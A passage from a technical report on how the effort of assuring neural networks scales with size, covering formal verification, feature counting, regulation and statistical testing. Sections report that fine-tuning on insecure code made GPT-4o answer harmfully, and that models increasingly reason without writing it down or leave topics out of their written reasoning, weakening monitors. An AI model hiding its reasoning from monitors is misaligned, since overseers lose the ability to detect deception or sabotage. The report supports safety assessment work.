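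The new algorithms are unlikely to make verification faster soon. For n variables, the running time of OpenAI's algorithm is roughly 2 raised to a constant times n × log log n / √(log n). If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are base 2, the exponent for 300 variables is slightly more than 300, which is no better than trying every combination. The exponent falls to half of n only when n reaches 2^256. Fortnow adds that the algorithm gives nothing new for some other NP problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. The same may be true of network verification. The ACAS Xu results also show that worst-case running time is a poor guide to how long a particular network will take to verify.

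### Sampling instead of searching

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee without any access to a network's neurons or weights. The user makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common answer. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version of the guarantee in 2019. If the noise has standard deviation σ and at least a share p of all possible noisy copies (more than half) would get the same answer, then no change to the input smaller than this radius can alter the majority answer:

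radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual inputs. If σ is 0.25 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58.

The total computation is the number of samples times the computation per run. If a larger network takes ten times as much computation to run, the guarantee does too, but the number of samples need not change. That number depends on how precisely and confidently the user wants to estimate p, and unstable neurons don't affect it.

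The guarantee is weaker than a proof about the original network. It has a small chance of being wrong, because p is estimated from samples, and it applies only to the majority vote. A system that relies on the guarantee must also take a vote on every input during use, which multiplies the computation it needs. Each new input needs its own guarantee, so the effort still depends on the number of properties.

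### Checking every point in a table

When a network has only a few inputs and its developers already know the right output for each combination of input values, they can check every combination. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for simplified, open-source relatives of ACAS Xu and its counterpart for climbing and descending. The horizontal system has 40 networks. Each covers 32 distances, 41 directions and 41 headings, or 53,792 points, so the whole system has about 2.2 million points. The vertical system has nine networks with about 4 million points each.

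The team ran each network on all of its points and stored the inputs it got wrong in a lookup table with the right answers. During use, the system checks this table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there, so the combined system is correct at every point. The networks in the best designs got at least 97% of the points right. A less accurate network would need a larger table, but the system would still be correct.

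The computation needed for checking is the number of points times the computation for one run. Extra neurons affect only the computation per run, but extra inputs multiply the number of points. Doubling the number of values for each of the three inputs would multiply the points by eight. The horizontal system also assumes that both aircraft fly at 200 feet per second. Allowing ten values for each speed would multiply the points by 100. The team notes that the full ACAS specifications have up to 10,000 times as many points as its simplified versions.

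The guarantee also applies only at the chosen points, but real aircraft fly between them. An earlier version of Safety Nets used formal verification to cover 304,000 continuous boxes, but only for fixed speeds and a single moment in the encounter. Both versions depend on a table that contains the correct advice. The developers of a runway-debris detector have no such table for all possible images.

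### Proofs about code

Engineers have been proving properties of ordinary programs for much longer. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that its proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Of those, 11 were specific to seL4 and the rest went into reusable tools and methods. At COCOMO's 152 hours per person-month, 11 person-years is about 2.3 hours per line of C, a little over twice Solcept's rough figure of one hour per line for certified software.

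The size of the statement being proved is also a useful predictor of proof effort. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues analyzed the seL4 proofs and two other large collections in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification* (2015). Across 15,018 results and about 215,000 lines of proof, they found that the size of a proof grew roughly with the square of the size of its statement, counting the definitions on which the statement depends. The ACAS Xu properties show no such pattern. All are short, but some took hundreds of times as long to prove as others.

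AI has since greatly reduced the human effort needed to prove properties of code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the verification company Theorem. Software converted existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input up to 64 MB could cause a memory error. According to the Russian technology news site OpenNET (2026), the proofs total about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. The method could cover so many libraries partly because "no memory errors" means much the same thing in each.

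### Properties nobody can write down

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes deciding what to prove and how to model it. They work for a company that sells verification, but the point applies even more strongly to neural networks. To prove that a debris detector reports every object that could damage an aircraft, its developers would have to define the set of all images that contain such an object. They trained a network because nobody could write that definition. They could instead prove that small pixel changes don't alter the answer for particular images, but they would learn little about how the detector handles rain or unfamiliar debris.

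Even for a network with only five physical inputs, engineers can write the wrong property. Katz and colleagues checked whether "clear of conflict" could ever get the worst score when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. It could in 35 of the 36 networks they tested. This later proved acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which may have been to turn.

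The safeNLP benchmark shows how difficult it is to specify a property for a language network. Its networks classify sentences, for example to recognize when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. For each sentence, the benchmark includes several rewrites that keep its meaning and defines the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the versions. A verifier can try to prove that the network gives every point in the box the right label, which takes fairly little computation because the network has only about 4,000 parameters. But the box may leave out other ways of asking the same question and include points that match no sentence at all. Someone has to collect and read more sentences to find out how well the box represents the meaning.

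## Whether larger models contain more to examine

Parameter count could still matter indirectly. A larger language model usually knows more facts and can do more things than a smaller one, and an assessor may need evidence about each fact and ability. If the number of facts and abilities grew in step with the number of parameters, assessors could use parameter count to estimate assurance effort, even though nobody can trace a single weight. Checking this requires a way to count what a model has learned.

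### Counting features

Researchers who study the internals of networks often count features. A feature is a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in code, that a network represents as a direction in its internal activity. Networks seem to hold many more features than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each pattern of activity as a sum of a few entries from a long list called a dictionary. They then read the texts that activate an entry to work out what it stands for.

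In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. They counted an entry as live if it was active at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Dictionary entries | Live entries | Entries for San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | About 1.0 million | 1 |
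| 4.2 million | About 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33.6 million | About 12 million | 11 |

The model is the same in every row, so the count depends heavily on the dictionary, much as a count of requirements depends on their level of detail. Larger dictionaries also included new concepts, such as a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest one. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete. Claude could list every London borough, but the dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

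Whether a concept gets its own entry in an autoencoder's dictionary depends mostly on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live entries. Training computation is proportional to the number of entries times the amount of data, and they expect the data to grow in proportion to the entries, so ten times as many entries would take about a hundred times as much computation.

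More recent work supports the estimate for data. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found that a 16,000-entry dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B stopped benefiting from new data at 20 to 40 million distinct tokens, and a 128,000-entry dictionary at 160 to 320 million. Replaying the same data many times cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss of quality.

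Human effort would be the larger burden if someone had to read every entry. At one minute each, 12 million live entries would take 200,000 hours, about three-quarters of the total for the fly-by-wire software described earlier. In practice, language models can write the descriptions, and most features, like those for San Francisco, have little to do with safety. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception, but they warn that knowing about lies is different from telling them, so finding a relevant feature doesn't settle whether a model will deceive.

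### Whether the count grows with the model

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that larger models needed larger dictionaries for an equally accurate reconstruction of their activity when the number of active entries was held fixed. They also trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's activity with the dictionary's reconstruction, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

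Koriagin and colleagues saw the same tendency in the Qwen3 models. A dictionary of 32,000 entries explained 79.6% of the variation in activity in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. On Llama, each doubling of the dictionary added two to three percentage points. At that rate, the larger Qwen3 model would need about four times as many entries to match the smaller one, and it has 4.7 times as many parameters. The dictionary size needed therefore appears roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but this estimate rests on two models and a rate measured on a third. The larger model's activity also consists of twice as many numbers, which could make it harder to reconstruct even if the model held no more concepts.

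Dictionary size may also overstate the number of concepts. Some features are continuous, such as the time of year, which a network could represent as a position on a circle. An autoencoder can cover a circle with four dictionary entries or dozens, and each extra entry improves the reconstruction slightly. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, simulated a dictionary of 100 million entries in which one common feature was continuous. That feature took up most of the entries, and the dictionary found only 3 million features. The researchers could not establish whether real autoencoders behave this way, and on some of their artificial shapes, extra entries soon stopped improving the reconstruction.

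### Skills in order of use

If features are discrete, the theory of Michaud and colleagues predicts that autoencoders learn them in order of frequency. They took this pattern from the quantization model, which Eric Michaud, Ziming Liu, Uzay Girit and Max Tegmark proposed in 2023 to explain why language models improve so steadily as they grow. The model assumes that skills and pieces of knowledge come in indivisible units, called quanta, and that training picks up the most often used ones first. It also assumes that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(1+α). If each skill takes up about the same number of parameters, a network with N parameters learns a number of skills proportional to N. The error that remains comes from the skills it hasn't learned:

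remaining error ∝ N^(−α)

The measured α for Pythia, a family of open language models, is about 0.083. At that value, ten times as many parameters would bring ten times as many skills but remove only 17% of the remaining error, because the new skills are so rarely needed. A tester who samples ordinary use would hardly notice most of them, but even a rarely needed skill could be dangerous, such as planning the synthesis of a toxin.

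The quantization model offers the best theoretical argument that assurance effort grows with parameter count, but it is still a hypothesis. The 2023 team confirmed it on artificial tasks they had built from separate skills, and the evidence from real language models is only suggestive. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (2026) notes that there is still no comprehensive theory of scaling. Even under the quantization model, a network can't learn a skill that its training data rarely calls for, so parameter count sets only an upper limit on the skills it contains.

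### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Planning an assurance budget also requires knowing in advance what a larger model will be able to do. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters and then improved sharply. If that is typical, tests of a small model are little help in estimating the assurance work its successor will need.

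Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^5. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score for complete answers rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. Partial credit would show gradual progress. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they found in one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules that give no credit for close answers.

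Their argument makes forecasting more feasible, since a developer can track partial credit in small models. But someone who needs the whole sum to be right still sees the jump. The quantization model is consistent with both views, because each skill can appear abruptly while the average over thousands of them improves smoothly.

Wei and colleagues' own results are stronger evidence against parameter count as a guide to what a model can do. GPT-3 could do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models could do the same arithmetic only at 68 billion. On 14 other tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not.

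### Different behavior at the same size

Training data explains much of this variation. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on more than four times as much text as its earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion. Training each took about the same amount of computation, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every test. Under the quantization model, this means the smaller network had learned more skills.

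Further training can change a model's behavior without adding parameters. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned to follow instructions, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. An assessor who had approved GPT-4o would have had to redo much of the work for the fine-tuned version. Connecting a model to a web browser or a company's files can change what it does without changing its weights.

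OpenAI's figures show that much of the progress in models can come from outside the first phase of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how badly they predict text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although the models are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress between them therefore came from later training and from teaching models to reason at length.

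Larger models can even be easier to assure. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that larger models were better at estimating how likely their answers were to be right, at least on multiple-choice questions. But Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in 2024 that larger and more heavily trained models declined fewer questions, and often gave plausible wrong answers to questions that older models would not have answered.

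### Reasoning that models don't write down

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is easy to check, since a second model can scan it for signs of deception or sabotage. Its value as evidence depends on how much of its reasoning the first model needs to write out.

In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models need to write out less and less of their reasoning. Without any written working, GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a topic out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's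 full report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than expected.

Model size is only one of the causes of better unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that lower perplexity and some changes in architecture also improve it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives GPT-6 Astra as an example of such a change in architecture. The model reportedly passes its activations through the same layers several times, which adds hidden computation without adding parameters.

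The evidence on how far models can control what they write is less consistent. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI compared two families of open-weight models and found that larger models had slightly more control, though the effect tapered off, and that additional training reduced control. Wang and colleagues find that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards models for reasoning that is informative about their output. It made three models easier to monitor after earlier training had made their reasoning less revealing.

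Less informative reasoning doesn't change the number of behaviors to check, but each one takes more tests or a closer look at the network's internal activity. In an effort estimate, it therefore acts like one of COCOMO's effort multipliers. The multiplier rises as a model gets better at predicting text, which depends on data and design as well as parameters.

### Why regulators count computation

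The European Union's AI Act nevertheless uses a measure of scale. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer can contest the presumption. If it stands, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

The European Commission can change the threshold by itself. Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025) reported that France and Germany wanted it raised. A review was among the Commission's priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April the Commission had not committed to an update,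 with enforcement due to start in August and tens of models about to pass the threshold.

Regulators find training computation attractive as a measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters after about 1.7 trillion. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that a computation threshold works well as a first filter for deciding which models deserve scrutiny, but should not by itself determine what developers must do about them.

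A filter of this kind is a trigger, like NASA's $2 million threshold for using a second cost model, which isn't a way to estimate what a project will cost. The AI Act imposes the same duties on a model trained with 10^27 operations as on one that barely passes 10^25, and the effort of meeting them depends on what the models can do and how people use them. The Act reflects this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, as well as the tasks a model can perform, the tools it can access and the number of its users.

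Pachocki proposes perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. Unlike a count of operations, it would reflect improvements from more efficient training methods. But it would not capture anything that happens after the first phase of training, and thezvi adds that companies' scores are hard to compare because their data and their models' ways of splitting text into tokens differ.

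## How many tests a failure-rate claim needs

An assessor can also use statistical testing, which means running the network on inputs like those it will receive in use and counting the failures, without considering its size or internals. This supports claims such as "the runway-debris detector is wrong on fewer than 1 in 10,000 images, with 95% confidence". A short calculation gives the number of tests such a claim needs.

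Suppose the detector is wrong on a share p of images. It gets one randomly chosen image right with probability 1 − p. If the images are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). The assessor wants a detector this bad to have only a small chance, α, of passing every test. Setting e^(−pn) to at most α and taking logarithms gives the zero-failure rule:

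n ≥ ln(1/α) / p

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is about 3, so claiming fewer than 1 error in 10,000 requires about 30,000 tests without a failure. If someone needs a minute to check each answer, that is 500 hours of work, or a little over three of COCOMO's person-months. Raising the confidence to 99% requires about 50% more tests, and claiming a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many.

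The 95% confidence level means that a system with a failure rate above the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, as Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. This differs from the probability that the system meets the limit, which also depends on what the assessor had reason to believe before testing.

Test results can still support the claim if the detector fails a few tests. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) presents Langford's exact rule for any number of failures, which can't be tightened without further assumptions. The table applies this rule to the same claim at 95% confidence. The assessor has to set the number of tests in advance, because adding tests until the result looks good enough weakens the claim.

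| Failures seen | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |
| 10 | 170,000 |

None of these numbers depends on the parameter count. An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters and a language model with a trillion both need 30,000 tests to support the same claim.

The number of parameters does affect how much computation each test takes. For every token, a language model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter (one it uses for that token). With 100 billion active parameters and 1,000 tokens per test, 30,000 tests take about 6 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the AI Act's 10^25 threshold for presumed systemic risk. A model with ten times as many active parameters would need ten times the computation, but people would have the same number of answers to check.

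### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aviation's most quoted safety requirement is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures per hour. By the zero-failure rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for 10,000 copies running at once.

Two papers made this argument about ordinary software in 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a 10^-9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10^-9 per hour. The first failure would take 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

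Butler and Finelli also looked at several ways to shorten the test, including running the system faster than in real use. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait for a failure falls to 1.3 years. But a digital flight control system receives ten or more inputs per second, so it has little idle time between inputs to cut.

Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% to 0.08% per input over its first six bug fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

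Engineers could instead have separate teams write three versions and use the majority output. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independent versions would produce. Butler and Finelli add that directly measuring such rare joint failures takes as long as testing the whole system.

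Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result using Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer with no useful prior belief, a system that has run for a given number of hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for the same number again without failing. A system would therefore need a billion hours of failure-free testing to have a 50% chance of running for another billion hours without failing.

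Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure rate testing can demonstrate depends on the system and the budget. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, although people often cite them for one. They note that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerns whether the simulation and the method for judging failures are trustworthy.

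They also criticize DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, for requiring a failure probability too low for anyone to demonstrate and then accepting other evidence instead, such as traces and coverage. A neural network's weights provide little of that other evidence, so its developers depend more heavily on tests.

### Why training data is weaker evidence

The zero-failure rule applies only to inputs that played no part in training or choosing the network. Machine-learning researchers call these held-out data and often use a more general bound, Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − δ and m held-out tests:

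true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) shows that the proof treats the network as fixed before anyone draws the test data, so the network's size doesn't affect the result. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) points out that any two of the number of tests, the precision and the confidence determine the third. Under Hoeffding's inequality, with 30,000 tests and 95% confidence, the true error could be up to 0.7 percentage points above the measured error. Narrowing that gap to 0.01 points, or 1 in 10,000, would take 150 million tests. The zero-failure rule needs only 30,000 tests for the same precision because it applies only to a perfect score. Hoeffding's inequality also covers networks that are wrong half the time, for which chance affects the measured error most.

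Reusing the tests to choose a network weakens the evidence. Suppose developers train 100 versions of the detector and keep one that passes every test. Each bad version had its own chance of passing by luck, so the developers need (ln 100 + ln(1/α)) / p tests, or about 76,000 instead of 30,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives the general rule, in which searching a set of models adds the logarithm of the set's size. The rule applies when the versions are fixed before testing. If developers study the failures and retrain to remove them, they need fresh tests.

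Training searches a much larger set, because it can reach any combination of weights. An ACAS Xu network with 13,000 parameters of 32 bits each has 2^416,000 possible combinations, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 288,000. A perfect score on the training data would therefore support the 1-in-10,000 claim only with about 2.9 billion training examples. Unlike the number of held-out tests, the number of training examples this calculation requires grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

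A more refined measure, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, is the largest number of inputs that a type of network can label in every possible way, given the right weights for each labeling. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that, for ReLU networks of practical shapes, the VC dimension can grow in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers times the logarithm of the number of weights. The resulting bounds are useless for large networks because they often allow error rates above 100%, according to *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026).

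Researchers have obtained tighter bounds by counting the bits in a compressed model instead of its parameters. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Because this ratio stays fixed as the models grow, the bound doesn't loosen with size, and even tightens somewhat. But in their typical example, the bound still allows the loss on new text to be almost twice the loss on training text.

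In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) derived bounds within 6–11% of fine-tuned models' measured accuracy by compressing the fine-tuning changes by an average factor of almost 15,000. That is impressive for bounds from training data but far too loose for a claim of 1 error in 10,000. Many such bounds also cover only the compressed model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) gives the example of a bound that covers a version of LLaMA 2 with two bits per parameter, but not necessarily the original. For a separate data set that had played no part in choosing the model, Zhu and colleagues' bound had no compression term, only a Hoeffding term.

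### Separate claims for separate conditions

Deployment scope affects the number of tests partly through the number of conditions that need their own claim. Suppose the detector has to work in 12 conditions, and rain at night accounts for 1% of its use. If an assessor draws 30,000 images in proportion to use, only about 300 will show rain at night. A perfect score then supports a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000 over all conditions together, but only fewer than 1 in 100 for rain at night.

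Making a separate failure-rate claim of 1 in 10,000 for each of C conditions takes C times as many tests as making it for one, even if the detector's parameters, code and task stay the same. Twelve conditions take 360,000 tests, unless evidence from one condition carries over to another. If the assessor wants 95% confidence that all 12 claims are true, each claim needs a smaller α, and the total rises to about 658,000.

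The pooled claim may be enough for an operator who cares only about the total number of errors and expects the mix of conditions to stay the same. It is of little use to someone who always lands at night. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, assess software within one "operational slice" at a time, such as a signalized city intersection on a dry day, at 10 to 15 meters per second, with one software version. The number of slices, like the number of requirements, depends on how narrowly someone defines them.

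### How total use changes the target

The second way is through the amount of use. If people will use a system U times and can tolerate F failures on average over all that use, the failure rate can be at most F/U. Putting this into the zero-failure rule gives:

n ≥ ln(1/α) × U / F

If they can tolerate only one failure, the assessor needs about three times as many tests as there will ever be uses.

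Suppose the detector checks 1,000 images a day at one airport for ten years, and the operator can accept ten errors in that time. The claim needs about 1.1 million tests. If ten airports use the detector and the operator still accepts only ten errors in total, the claim needs about 11 million.

The same effect appears in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini note that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that meets the requirement of 10^-9 failures per hour still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years. For 10,000 aircraft flying the same hours each, the chance would be about 65%. Bringing it back to 10% would require a failure rate ten times lower, and ten times as much testing to demonstrate it.

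Whether more use calls for a lower failure rate depends on what risk a regulator will accept. A regulator who wants to limit each passenger's risk can keep the same rate however many aircraft fly, but total use matters if the goal is to prevent even a single disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon.

### Forecasting rare behaviors

When a language model answers billions of queries a day, its developers can't run several times as many tests as the model will have uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to get more information from each test. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. They estimated each query's probability of producing the harmful behavior, even if no harmful answer had appeared. They then used the ten highest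 probabilities to forecast how the highest probability would rise with more queries.

In this method, the logarithm of the highest probability of a harmful answer to any one query shrinks in size by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The base-10 logarithm has gone from −6 to −4, so its size has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the highest probability will be about 1 in 460 among 10,000 queries and 1 in 60 among 100,000.

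Jones and colleagues tested this on simulated attempts to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. By the zero-failure rule, 900 clean tests would support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 300.

The forecasts need fewer tests but give a weaker result, because they assume that a trend continues and lack the guaranteed confidence of the zero-failure rule. Across all the settings for this task, they underestimated the highest risk 34% of the time. They also depend heavily on which queries are in the small sample. The experiments extended at most three orders of magnitude beyond that sample and assumed that later queries would be of the same kind, but real attackers change their queries when the first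 ones fail.

### When the assumptions fail

The zero-failure rule assumes that the test data is unused, that the tests are independent and follow the operational profile, and that someone can reliably recognize a failure.

A wrong profile can invalidate the claim without any change to the network. Suppose the detector is wrong on 1 in 100 night images and never wrong by day. If 1% of its images come from night flights, the overall error rate is 1 in 10,000. If the airport extends its hours and night images rise to 20% of the total, the error rate becomes 1 in 500. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure always applies to a product in a particular environment, and say they knew of no way to convert it for a different environment.

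Tests are often less independent than they look. A camera that records 30 frames per second produces 30,000 images in 17 minutes, but they may all show one runway in the same light. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe how failures can cluster because a system stays in difficult conditions or because a first failure corrupts its internal state. They also found that if an assessor doubts independence and starts with too little confidence in the system, further failure-free tests can eventually reduce that confidence. A very long run without failures may suggest that the tests were correlated rather than that the system is reliable.

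If the judge misses half of all failures, the assessor needs twice as many clean tests to support the same claim. If the judge wrongly reports a failure once in 1,000 answers, 30,000 tests will produce about 30 false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one.

Sometimes testers can't observe the right answer. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can brake a self-driving car. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the recording doesn't show whether braking was necessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad found that if the records don't also distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they tried to use the data cautiously.

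### Starting from earlier evidence

Assessors usually have some evidence before testing, such as proofs, simulations or experience with similar systems, and a Bayesian calculation can combine it with test results. But a complete prior belief, with a probability for every possible failure rate, includes assumptions that nobody can justify. Zhao and colleagues avoid this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a partial belief, and the method finds the complete belief consistent with it that gives the least confidence in the claim.

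Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the debris detector fails on at most one image in a million. In the worst case consistent with this belief, there is a 90% chance that the failure rate is exactly one in a million and a 10% chance that it is just above 1 in 10,000. The odds in favor of the lower rate start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Each test without a failure raises the odds slightly, and about 7,500 such tests are enough. The table gives the results for other starting points.

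| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in a million | Clean tests for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52,000 |
| 50% | 30,000 |
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

For self-driving cars, the same method requires 69 million failure-free miles instead of 275 million if the assessor starts out 90% confident that the cars meet the target failure rate, and 476 million if the assessor starts out 10% confident. No number of failure-free tests can support a claim stricter than that target, which in this case is one in a million.

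The reduction in testing is justified only as far as evidence supports the starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that confidence on a simple backup system that can stop the car without machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. Part of the assurance effort would then depend on the backup's requirements and code.

A good record with earlier products is harder to use as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no other information should give the next project a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its own target. Reaching 90% takes eight successful projects. If the target is one failure in a million, confirming at 95% confidence that each of those projects met it would take about 3 million tests or uses per project without a failure.

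## Training data as the unit of assurance in aviation guidance

A test result applies only to inputs like those tested. Similarly, a neural network learns its behavior from examples and may fail in conditions they leave out. Aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence about the training data in place of a trace from each requirement to the code.

In 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, said that assurance should shift to the data and the learning process (quoted in Aviation Today, 2021). Under this approach, which EASA named learning assurance, the developer has to show that it found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements on data that wasn't used to train it.

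Engineers still keep a trace, but it starts from the data. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer describe a record that runs from the raw data through preparation and training to the delivered model. An investigator can use it to find out which data set and training run produced a faulty network, but not why any particular weight has its value.

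### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V. The left side shows requirements being broken down into designs and parts, and the right side shows the parts and the whole system being tested. In a 2019–2020 project called CoDANN (Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks), EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, added a second V for learning.

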